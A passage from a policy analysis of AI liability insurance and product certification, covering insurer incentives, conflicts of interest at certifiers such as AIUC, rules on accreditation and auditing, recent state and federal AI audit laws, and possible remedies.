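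Trout's argument for crude pricing is more persuasive. If premiums rise with the number of conversations an agent handles, a vendor pays more as it expands, even if the insurer can't judge how careful the vendor is. This discourages companies from deploying risky products too widely. But an insurer can count conversations without a certificate, so the argument does little to support AIUC's business.

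Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable. In 2017, the year of the destructive NotPetya attack, insurers paid about 32 cents in claims for each dollar of premium. Trout attributes a sharp rise in claims in 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, but Schwarcz and Wolff date the ransomware surge from 2019, before the pandemic. Either way, insurers can profit by charging enough to cover claims, so their profits don't show that customers became more secure.

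Studies that measured actual harm give mixed results. Trout cites one in which drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them became 30 percent safer. Other studies found that insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies less careful, while insurance against disasters such as leaking storage tanks seemed to make them more careful. Trout concludes that insurers can do most about catastrophes and much less about small accidents caused by products.

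That conclusion supports insuring the companies that develop the most powerful AI models more than it supports AIUC's current business. Refund agents mostly make small mistakes. People in the industry also told Trout that insurers give far more attention to policies above roughly $100 million, and AIUC's policies cover at most $50 million.

### Fire, boilers and nuclear power

Trout and colleagues begin their case for AI insurance with Philadelphia, where Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurer in 1752. It encouraged people to build in brick, spread advice on preventing fires and improved firefighters' equipment. This probably helped, but the example doesn't show how much, because a growing city might have turned to brick anyway and careful owners may have been the keenest to buy insurance. A study of Swiss housing insurance that Trout cites is better evidence, because it found that monopoly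 insurers invested more in preventing losses. AI insurers have competitors, so they have less reason to do so.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) says liability insurance made boilers, among other things, safer by requiring inspections. Boilers would be a good test of whether insurers reduce harm or only claims, because an explosion is hard to hide. But better materials and government inspections could also have prevented explosions, so a fall in their number wouldn't be enough to show that insurance worked. A fair comparison would look at explosion rates for insured and uninsured boilers of the same age and design under the same laws.

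After the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made liability insurance compulsory for American nuclear plants, insurers formed a pool called American Nuclear Insurers. Its inspectors visit the plants, and plants that do badly pay higher premiums. According to Trout, the inspectors' ratings match the government regulator's reports and the industry's own safety index reasonably well. Insurers can therefore judge the safety of individual plants, at least when they employ nuclear engineers and have no competitors.

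It is harder to know whether the insurers made the plants safer. Trout says that serious safety incidents fell by more than 90 percent, "in no small part thanks to insurers". But the government was also regulating the plants, and engineers were improving them. Reddy, in a blog post on AI liability, describes another influence, an industry body that monitored safety. Plant operators created it partly because they might have to help pay for one another's accidents. The fall in incidents can't show how much each contributed.

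Nuclear insurers seem to have judged the danger better than the government. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation. The most recent government report at the time had estimated one per 20,000 years, and later accident data supported the insurers' estimate. Trout treats this as evidence of accurate pricing, but insurers usually charge extra for a new and uncertain risk, so caution may partly explain why their estimate was closer.

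### Harms that no policy pays for

An insurer may prevent every loss it can and still ignore harm it doesn't have to pay for. Some victims have nobody to sue. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that software companies routinely disclaim all liability in their contracts, although courts stopped accepting similar disclaimers for physical products. Other victims never learn what caused their loss. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that if a criminal uses an AI model to write malicious software, the victim and the insurer may never discover it. Trout concedes that insurers also struggle with injuries that appear years later and with harm spread thinly over many people.

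Policy limits also exclude some harm from insurance claims. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* imagines an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its maker and exhaust any insurance, so the maker would have no financial reason to care whether the disaster could be even worse. The same applies on a smaller scale to a start-up with a $1 million policy and little money of its own.

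Insurers may exclude the events that worry the public most. Many cyber insurers exclude attacks by foreign states or on critical infrastructure, according to Schwarcz and Wolff. An AI carrier with similar exclusions would save nothing on claims by asking AIUC to test whether an agent could help someone attack a power station.

Trout and the related article give figures for three large disasters that show how much the insured share can vary.

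| Event | Insured loss | Total loss | Total divided by insured |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | $32.5 billion | About $80 billion | 2.5 |
| NotPetya cyberattack, 2017 | $3 billion | About $10 billion | 3.3 |
| CrowdStrike software failure, 2024 | $0.4 billion to $1.5 billion | Tens of billions | At least 13, if the total was $20 billion or more |

These rough estimates suggest that a tenfold gap between harm and insured loss is realistic for AI. The gap could be larger after a catastrophe. Trout and colleagues warn that about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover.

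### How strict the certificate should be

Suppose the refund agent's 10,000 leaks a year cause $1 million in harm, an average of $100 each. Insurers pay only $100,000, because most victims never find out where a thief got their details. The vendor can choose among three sets of safeguards, and the certifier sets its pass mark by weighing each set's cost against the losses it prevents.

| Safeguards | Leaks per 1,000 conversations | Yearly cost | Cost plus insured loss | Cost plus all harm |
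|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | $0 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Filter | 5 | $20,000 | $70,000 | $520,000 |
| Filter and less access to customer data | 2 | $80,000 | $100,000 | $280,000 |
| Both, plus human review of unusual requests | 0.5 | $250,000 | $255,000 | $300,000 |

A certifier that counts only insured losses would require the filter and allow five leaks per 1,000 conversations. One that counts all the harm would also require limits on the agent's access to data, and would allow only two. Limiting access costs $60,000 and prevents $300,000 in harm, but it saves insurers just $30,000. Human review isn't worth its cost by either measure, even though the total harm is ten times the insured losses.

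A single disaster could set back the whole industry, so AIUC has a good commercial reason, beyond avoiding insured losses, to prevent a notorious catastrophe. It has a much weaker reason to prevent thousands of leaks that nobody traces to an AI agent.

### Clearer liability

The most direct remedy is to make companies pay for more of the harm they cause. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California working group on AI that insurance without liability probably won't work. If the refund company had to compensate every victim, even if it wasn't careless, and victims could find out about the leaks, insured losses would move closer to $1 million. AIUC and its carrier would then have a financial reason to adopt the stricter pass mark.

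Liability without fault also makes hiding evidence of carelessness less useful. Under ordinary negligence law, a company usually has to pay only if it was careless, and courts often judge carelessness by what others in the industry do. Trout observes that an insurer with most of the market may therefore prefer to keep industry standards low. AIUC could have this incentive if courts came to treat AIUC-1 as normal practice, because each new requirement would help plaintiffs sue insured vendors that had not yet met it.

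Trout cites the fall in workplace injuries as a success for clear liability. American laws made employers responsible for these injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. This is fairly weak evidence, because the fall that Trout measures began more than a decade after the laws, and machines were also becoming safer.

Geistfeld argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that liability without fault could cost the public more than it is worth. Many victims already have health insurance, and they would pay again through higher prices for products whose makers must insure the same injuries. The objection is serious for physical injuries but weaker for losses people haven't insured, which may include much of the harm from leaked data.

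Schwarcz and Wolff would rather start with compulsory reporting, audits and tests than wait for insurers. They and Trout welcome California's 2025 law that requires large AI developers to report on their safeguards. Better reporting would also give insurers the kind of data that cyber insurers lacked for two decades.

### Mutual insurers and catastrophe bonds

For the largest risks, Trout wants AI developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If one developer caused a disaster, the others would help pay, so each would have a reason to watch the rest. The members could also share the cost of safety research and lend the mutual their engineers. Trout says that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers improving safety involve mutuals.

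Trout doubts that developers will do this unprompted. The law Trout prefers would require a few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion in cover for specified catastrophes. They couldn't use an insurer owned by a single developer, because it wouldn't be independent. Conversations with insurers suggested that ordinary carriers might charge 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and would probably refuse to offer much more than $500 million. If the developers didn't form a mutual, the government could make insurers create a joint pool like the one for nuclear risks.

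A mutual insurer owned by AI developers would stop them from ignoring the cost of one another's accidents, but it would not close the gap between insured loss and harm. Its members would still gain by excluding harms they don't have to pay for. They might also agree on a lenient standard, so outsiders should have seats on the board and access to the test results.

AI Frontiers describes a catastrophe bond scheme in which investors would put cash into a separate fund and the AI developer would pay them interest. If a defined disaster happened, the fund would pay for the damage and the investors would lose some or all of their money. Because the fund would already hold the cash, victims could be paid even if the insurer went bankrupt. Woods and Wolff list catastrophe bonds for cyber risks among existing products.

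AI Frontiers assumes that expected losses would be 2 percent of the fund each year. Investors would also want four to six times that amount for taking such an uncertain risk, so developers would pay a total of 10 to 14 percent of the fund each year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support a fund of $350 million to $500 million. That would be useful, but it is tiny compared with the cost of the disasters in the table above.

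The bonds are also meant to reward safety, because a developer with a better score on an independent risk index would pay less interest. Suppose the safest developer paid 10 percent and the riskiest 14 percent. On $100 million of cover, the difference would be $4 million a year, a small sum for companies that already spend hundreds of millions on safety research and compliance. If the developers chose and paid for the index, its producer would also have the same conflicts of interest as a credit rating agency. Investors would have good reason to object to lenient scores, which would leave them with too little interest for the risk.

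The terms must also define what counts as a disaster. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow, while paying as soon as an AI system gains access to a certain amount of computing power would be fast but might pay out when nobody has been harmed. AI Frontiers suggests setting money aside when a technical failure occurs and releasing it once a court confirms who is liable. That would still leave out victims who have nobody to sue.

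Some losses would be too large for investors as well. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government cover these and charge developers a fee for each large model they train. The government did something similar for nuclear plants, but it based the fee on a plant's maximum power output, so operators couldn't lower it by running the plant more carefully. Trout would instead base the fee on a regular survey that pays experts for informative estimates of the risk. Developers could then lower their fee by taking precautions that experts believe reduce the risk, even before any disaster had produced a claim.

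## Rules on who may certify, insure, choose and pay

Governments and standards bodies have long had rules on conflicts of interest. Those rules bind accredited certifiers, accountants and licensed insurance firms, so a private AI certificate can fall outside nearly all of them. New AI laws add independence rules for auditors of the most powerful models, but they usually let the developer choose its auditor.

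### What accreditation forbids

ISO/IEC 17065 is the international standard that organizations must follow to be accredited to certify products and services. The 2012 edition bars a certifier, and any company it controls, from designing, making, distributing or maintaining the products it certifies. It also bars them from consulting for certification clients, where consulting means taking part in the design, production or maintenance of the product. A certifier may explain a requirement or a test result, because the client still decides what to do about it.

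The standard permits other combinations that AIUC's critics dislike. A certifier may write the requirements itself and charge the companies it certifies. It may also do the testing, as long as someone who took no part in the evaluation makes the final decision. Selling insurance to clients isn't on the list of banned activities. But the certifier must look for threats to its impartiality, including those from finances, contracts and commissions, and show how it removes or reduces them.

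ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of management systems, the policies and procedures an organization uses to run itself. It bars accredited certifiers from selling management-system consultancy to anyone, and normally requires them to wait two years before certifying a client that received such advice from a related firm. The standard treats client fees as a potential threat to impartiality but doesn't forbid them. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for certifying AI management systems, such as the AI expertise auditors need.

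Accreditation is voluntary unless a law, a contract or a customer requires it. Schellman and BSI must follow ISO/IEC 17021-1 when they certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, but that requirement doesn't bind AIUC when it decides who gets an AIUC-1 certificate.

AIUC could seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17065. It could probably keep its standard, its tests and its gap analysis, but it would have to stop building safeguards into the agents it certifies, which it has done for its smallest customer. That would remove a conflict of interest, but small vendors would have to hire another firm to build the safeguards.

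### Accountants and their clients

American accountants must be independent of a client when they issue a SOC 2 report on it. Their professional code bars them from holding shares in the client and from taking responsibility for the controls they examine. An accountant who audits a client's financial statements also can't take a commission for recommending a product, such as insurance, to that client.

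The ban on commissions covers work on financial statements and a few similar engagements. It doesn't expressly cover a client that buys only a SOC 2 report, although the accountant would have to disclose the commission and consider whether it threatened independence. Kvist chose SOC 2 as the model for AIUC-1, and even for SOC 2 work the rules don't clearly forbid an accountant from earning money from a client's insurance.

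The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a committee of independent directors to hire a listed company's auditor, rather than the managers whose accounts are under review. The lead partner must hand the client to a colleague after five years, and the auditor can't sell the client bookkeeping, actuarial work or several other services. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and gets most of its money from fees on listed companies. The company still pays its auditor, so these reforms mostly changed who chooses the auditor and who checks the work.

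Schellman and Sensiba must follow the accountants' code when they do work it covers. AIUC isn't an accounting firm, so the code doesn't apply to it.

### Insurance rules

The American model law on managing general agents (MGAs), which many states have adopted, limits the authority a carrier can delegate to an MGA. It requires a written contract and underwriting guidelines, forbids the MGA to commit the carrier to reinsurance, and keeps the MGA's managers off the carrier's board. It does not forbid an MGA to sell certificates to the companies that buy the policies.

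Many firms that call themselves MGAs don't meet the model law's definition. To qualify, a firm must write premiums equal to at least 5 percent of the carrier's surplus (roughly its assets minus its liabilities) in a quarter or a year. It must also either handle claims above a set size or negotiate reinsurance. For a carrier with a $2 billion surplus, the threshold is $100 million in premiums, or 500 policies at $200,000 each. A start-up that sells AI insurance for a large carrier could stay below that for years. Such a firm may still be supervised, because Lloyd's has its own rules for coverholders.

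Most states also ban insurers and agents from rebating, or offering customers valuable extras to get them to buy a policy. In 2020 the state regulators' national association amended its model law to allow free or discounted services that help customers assess or reduce the risk they are insuring. A free AI certificate might qualify if it came with a thorough test, and the certificate that Armilla promised with each policy might qualify too. A badge issued without real testing would be harder to justify. These laws mainly protect fair dealing among insurance buyers, so they wouldn't stop a certifier from passing a weak AI agent to sell a policy covering it at the normal price.

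Knight's *Managing conflicts of interest in insurance* sets out what Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) expects when one group underwrites a policy, sells it and provides related services. The FCA allows such groups, but they must identify and manage their conflicts and keep evidence that the controls work. It also expects each firm to show what value every link in the chain adds. Telling customers about a conflict isn't enough. Because the FCA can demand data and take enforcement action, these requirements are a much stronger safeguard than a disclosure on a website.

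The guidance binds only firms that the FCA regulates, and it is meant to protect customers who buy insurance. In bundled AI assurance, that customer is often the vendor. The vendor may be happy with an easy certificate and a cheap policy, while the retailer that relied on the certificate is harmed. The FCA could treat certification as a related service and examine how it affects the policy's price, but it would need to look beyond the policyholder to catch a certifier that was too lenient.

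### A firm that writes, tests, certifies and underwrites

The table applies these rules to combinations of roles in one firm. "Untouched" means that none of the rules above forbids the combination.

| Combination | Certifier accredited under ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifier without accreditation |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the standard and certifies | Allowed | Untouched |
| Tests and certifies | Allowed if a separate person decides | Untouched |
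| Repairs the agent and certifies it | Barred | Untouched |
| Sells the agent and certifies it | Barred | Untouched |
| Certifies and earns commission on the policy | Allowed with safeguards | Insurance rules govern the sale but not the certificate |
| Certifies and shares in the carrier's profit or loss | Allowed with safeguards | Insurance rules govern the contract with the carrier but not the certificate |

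Consumer protection law applies whether or not a certifier is accredited, so a certifier that lies about its tests risks a case like the FTC's against TRUSTe.

An accreditation body would have to decide what counts as an adequate safeguard against the influence of insurance income on certification. It might first ask AIUC to put insurance in a separate company whose staff take no part in certification decisions. This separation would be easy to check, but it might not prevent bias. Indian rating agencies favored their consulting clients even though separate subsidiaries did the consulting. A better safeguard would limit how much of the certifier's income depends on selling insurance.

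Profit commission is harder to judge by the usual rules, because they treat almost any financial interest in the outcome as a threat, while AIUC presents this one as a protection. The accreditation body should therefore judge it separately from ordinary commission.

### Illinois makes developers hire an auditor

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most powerful models (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks.

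Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the developer chooses the auditor and may pay it. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the payment depend on the audit's results. The auditor has to explain how it manages conflicts of interest and disclose any that affect its staff.

These are sensible rules, but they leave much of the incentive conflict in place. The act doesn't require developers to change auditors periodically, and it doesn't stop them from replacing a strict one. No state agency licenses the auditors. The act doesn't define "financial interest" either. If the auditor were also an MGA, a carrier might pay it commission on the developer's insurance. The ban on payments tied to results covers only payments from the developer, so whether the auditor could accept this commission would depend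 on how a court interpreted "financial interest".

The audit also measures compliance more than safety. It checks whether the developer has published the required framework, followed it and has good internal controls. A developer that sets itself weak rules could follow them perfectly, much as a company can get a clean SOC 2 report on controls its own managers chose.

The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version, so the state could struggle to tell a careful audit from a superficial one. An insurer could learn more by refusing to cover a developer until it had read the whole report.

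### The FRONTIER Act adds a license

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to have a yearly compliance audit, under independence rules nearly identical to those in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the government. A developer counts as very large if it has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the past three years.

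The IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, so a company couldn't pass just by following weak rules of its own. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the developer and a federal official at the same time. The developer couldn't keep a bad report from the official, although it could still press the IVO to soften a draft.

The official, a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, could order another assessment at any time to check an IVO's findings. This resembles the rechecks in Gujarat, except that the bill doesn't require a random sample or a different assessor. The under secretary would also have to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding within 180 days. License applicants would have to prove they are independent of the AI industry, and the Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on whether IVOs are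 independent. A company like AIUC, which depends on AI vendors for its fees and has an Anthropic co-founder among its investors, might find it hard to prove its independence.

An IVO could lose its license if models it verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, but it could keep the license if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives the IVO a good reason to report faults, and perhaps to protect itself with very long lists of recommendations. The IVO would also have to judge whether the developer responded adequately, so it would be assessing repairs it had recommended itself.

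The developer would still choose its IVO, and very few developers would be large enough to need one. Suppose there are five such developers and five IVOs, each with one client. An IVO that upset its only client could lose all its income within months, while the government might take years to discover that an IVO had been lenient. If one IVO assessed all five developers, losing a client would cost it only a fifth of its income.

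The bill makes IVOs immune from claims over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by an IVO's willful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $1 billion in a cyberattack couldn't sue the IVO even if the IVO had lied. Immunity may be necessary to attract small expert firms, which one such lawsuit could bankrupt. But IVOs would then risk losing only their licenses and reputations, so the conflict rules would have to be strong.

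The bill went to a House committee on July 23, 2026, and was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. If enacted, it would override state rules on auditing frontier developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists Illinois's SB 315 as one of the laws the bill is meant to override.

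### Connecticut and California

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up a voluntary pilot program in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. The pilot runs from October 2027 to March 2031. If someone sues a company for an injury or property damage that its AI model caused, the company may show the court that an IVO had verified the model. This evidence isn't a complete defence, and the company can't use it against the state.

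The act requires each IVO to be an independent third party but doesn't define "independent". Applicants submit their own policies on conflicts of interest, and the department decides whether to accept them. The act doesn't specify who pays the IVO or bar an IVO from selling insurance to the companies it verifies. AIUC could apply, but the act refers to AI "models", so the department would have to decide whether a complete customer-service agent qualifies.

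Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says that an IVO system separates the builder, the tester and the standard-setter, and that in Connecticut the state sets the safety outcomes. Under the act, however, testers draft their own standards when they apply, proposing the harms they will check for, the level of risk they consider acceptable and the measurements they will use. The department can reject a weak proposal.

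The department can revoke an IVO's approval if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent and the harm reveals a serious weakness in the IVO's methods. This threat is useful, but the state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it takes effect, and few lawsuits will have finished by then. The state would learn more from the evaluation if the department also had an outside laboratory retest some verified models.

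The 2025 version of California's SB 813, which changed before the bill passed, would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by AI that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Such immunity could do more damage than an ordinary issuer-pays arrangement, because the developer would be paying for a certificate that also removed its victims' right to compensation. Insurers would then have fewer claims to pay and less reason to care whether the certificate was accurate.

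MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026) describes the final version of SB 813 as a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks. The Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6 on August 30, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, and the governor approved it on September 9, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Some accounts say that the bill failed, contrary to these records.

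| Law or bill | Who picks the verifier | Who pays | Main protection against conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Developer | Developer | No financial interests, and no payment tied to results |
| FRONTIER Act audit | Developer | Developer | Same as Illinois |
| FRONTIER Act verification | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Presumably the developer | Federal conflict rules and possible loss of license |
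| Connecticut pilot | Company seeking verification, from up to five approved IVOs | Not stated | Each IVO's own policy, subject to state approval |

The Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act apply to companies that train frontier models. A small vendor that builds a refund agent on someone else's model has no audit duty under either. For now, AIUC's ordinary customers will therefore depend mostly on voluntary rules.

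### The case for compulsory insurance

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay first published in AI Frontiers and later by the Institute for Law & AI, rejects the way these laws choose verifiers. It argues that developers would typically select and pay the IVOs that certify them, so IVOs could profit from low standards. It proposes making developers buy liability insurance instead, because an insurer that underestimated the danger would lose its own money.

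Compulsory insurance would also change who hires the experts. An insurer about to take on a $500 million risk has a reason to pay for a thorough assessment of how likely a disaster is. The developer would bear the cost through its premium but couldn't dismiss the assessor for finding too much risk. Because a developer without insurance would be breaking the law, insurers would have more power over it than they have over an AI vendor that can go without a policy.

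The proposal has several weaknesses. Developers would still choose their insurer, so insurers might loosen their standards to win business, as American mortgage insurers did even though they were risking their own capital. An insurer may also charge more for a dangerous model instead of refusing to cover it, and a rich developer might pay the very high premium and release the model anyway. And the incentive works only for harm that the policy covers, so lawmakers would have to specify the risks and the amount of cover.

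Supporters of IVOs have a reply to part of this, though it doesn't refer to the essay. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman mainly argue that insurers can't price AI risk until the law makes clear who is liable for what. They say only governments can decide this, set safety goals that bind every developer, or revoke a verifier's license. Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes the IVO model. Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no corporate donations.

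Their argument shows that insurance can't replace government, but compulsory insurance would itself be a government rule. The argument also doesn't answer the complaint about who picks the verifier. Hadfield and Freedman would have several IVOs compete for licenses by proving that their methods are sound. That competition should reward strict methods if the licensing agency is demanding. But once several IVOs have licenses, they also compete for clients, and leniency can help them win business.

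Fathom seems to recognize part of this problem. It writes that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better than compulsory checks for catastrophic risk, and it leaves open whether there should be one IVO or several. It also criticizes OpenAI's proposal because developers would hire their own auditors, who would not need a government license. The FRONTIER Act would require auditors to have a license but would still let developers hire them.

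Hadfield and Freedman also support legal benefits for verified developers. They cite an Ohio bill under which courts would presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise. This would encourage developers to get verified, but it could also make victims' claims fail more often and so weaken insurers' financial interest in preventing harm. Lawmakers who want to rely on insurers should therefore be wary of this protection.

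The law could combine licensing with insurance by requiring developers to buy insurance and letting the insurer choose a licensed IVO to inspect them. The government could still remove bad verifiers, and developers would not choose their own. Licensed IVOs might also provide the verification that cyber insurance lacked. According to CSIS, cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed verification that would have let insurers make clients reduce risk as well as price it. Unless insurers shared the IVOs' findings, each would have to pay for a separate inspection before offering a price.

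### What auditing researchers propose

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed proposals for keeping AI auditors independent. Auditors and developers would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping for a favorable auditor. People moving between AI companies and audit firms would have to wait before starting their new jobs. The paper also calls for urgent research into other ways of paying auditors.

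Their most important proposal may be an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modeled on the PCAOB. The government would approve its standards, and the nonprofit could revoke the accreditation of careless auditors. They also call for separate research into audit quality, funded by AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers. An outside nonprofit that accredits auditors would address Zeltser's complaint that AIUC accredits the auditors of its own standard.

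Brundage and colleagues also propose four assurance levels, which would show how far an auditor had relied on the developer's word. They say nobody can yet reach the highest level, at which the auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer. A buyer could use the levels to distinguish a review of documents from an examination of the system itself. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would expire automatically if those conditions changed. Under such a rule, an AIUC-1 certificate could lapse when the vendor gave its agent a new tool.

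The paper's authors include Dattani and Trout of AIUC, along with people from Fathom, UL Solutions and the Institute for Law & AI. Not every author endorses every proposal, but it is encouraging that people with competing business interests and policy views contributed to a paper that treats it as a serious problem that audited companies pay their auditors.

### Comparing the remedies

These proposals, together with the experience of other industries, suggest six main remedies. Each removes a different conflict.

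| Remedy | Conflict it removes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditors | Vendors reward leniency with repeat work | Auditors may still be careless | Some auditors won't know the product well |
| Pooled fees | Vendors withhold or negotiate payment | Vendors may still choose a lenient auditor | Someone has to set fees and run the pool |
| Repeat tests by outsiders | The certifier misreports results | The standard itself may be weak | Extra tests and secure access to agents |
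| Retained risk | The certifier profits from agents that cause claims | Harm that no policy covers | Capital to pay the certifier's share |
| Published refusals and claims | The certifier hides a lenient record | Fees still come from vendors | Vendors may report fewer incidents |
| Separate ownership | The certifier passes agents to sell insurance | Fees still come from vendors | The certifier loses its stake in claims |

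Assigning auditors probably does more to keep them strict than pooling their fees. Car inspectors in Chile were stricter where drivers could not choose their inspector, even though the drivers still paid them directly. Pooling fees helps less if vendors still choose their auditors, because auditors would need to please vendors to get the next job. Assignment works best among auditors with similar skills, so AIUC might keep separate lists of auditors for customer-service agents and coding agents.

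A pool can also be unfair to small vendors. If every vendor pays the same amount, a three-person company helps pay for the audit of a company with thousands of employees. Fees based on the size and complexity of the product would be fairer, but the pool's managers would have to set them without giving large vendors a say in how strict the audits are.

Repeat tests offer unusually good value. If an outside laboratory charged $20,000 to retest an agent, retesting a random fifth of certified agents would cost an average of $4,000 per certificate, or 5 percent of an $80,000 certification fee. Carriers could require this before accepting AIUC's results, without waiting for a new law. The laboratory shouldn't depend on AIUC for most of its income, or it would have a similar conflict of interest.

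Retained risk can be much more expensive. A certifier with a 20 percent stake in a $10 million policy could owe $2 million. If it sets aside the full amount and capital costs 10 percent a year, the stake costs $200,000 a year before any claims. The certifier can use the same $2 million to back several policies only if the agents they cover are unlikely to fail together, which rules out agents built on the same model.

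Publishing the number of refusals would take little effort, but the figures would have to include vendors that withdraw before a decision. AIUC could register every application before testing starts and later publish how many vendors passed, failed or withdrew. It wouldn't have to name those that withdrew. If other certifiers entered the market, they and AIUC could share a confidential register, which would show which vendors had applied to more than one.

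Claims take longer to interpret. If AIUC certifies 50 agents and 5 percent of them cause a claim each year, it should expect two or three claims. A certifier with 50 agents that are twice as risky should expect five. Chance could easily hide that difference in a single year, so buyers would need several years of claims data or the combined records of many carriers. Vendors would also have to report incidents honestly, which they are less likely to do if each report becomes public under their name.

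If certifiers and insurers must have separate owners, a certifier can't retain a share of the insurance risk. Without its insurance business, AIUC would no longer have a reason to pass a weak agent to earn a commission. It would also lose the profit commission that its founders say keeps it strict, and would again depend mainly on fees from vendors. A law that forced this separation without changing who chooses and pays the certifier would make AIUC much more like a credit rating agency.

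Carriers could get most of the benefit of both remedies by hiring the certifier themselves. A carrier would pay AIUC a flat fee for each test, whether or not the carrier then sold a policy, and add a bonus when an outside laboratory got similar results. AIUC would have money at stake without earning anything extra from a sale. Vendors would cover the cost through their premiums. Vendors that want a certificate without insurance would have no carrier to pay for the test, so they would still need an assigned auditor and a pooled fee.
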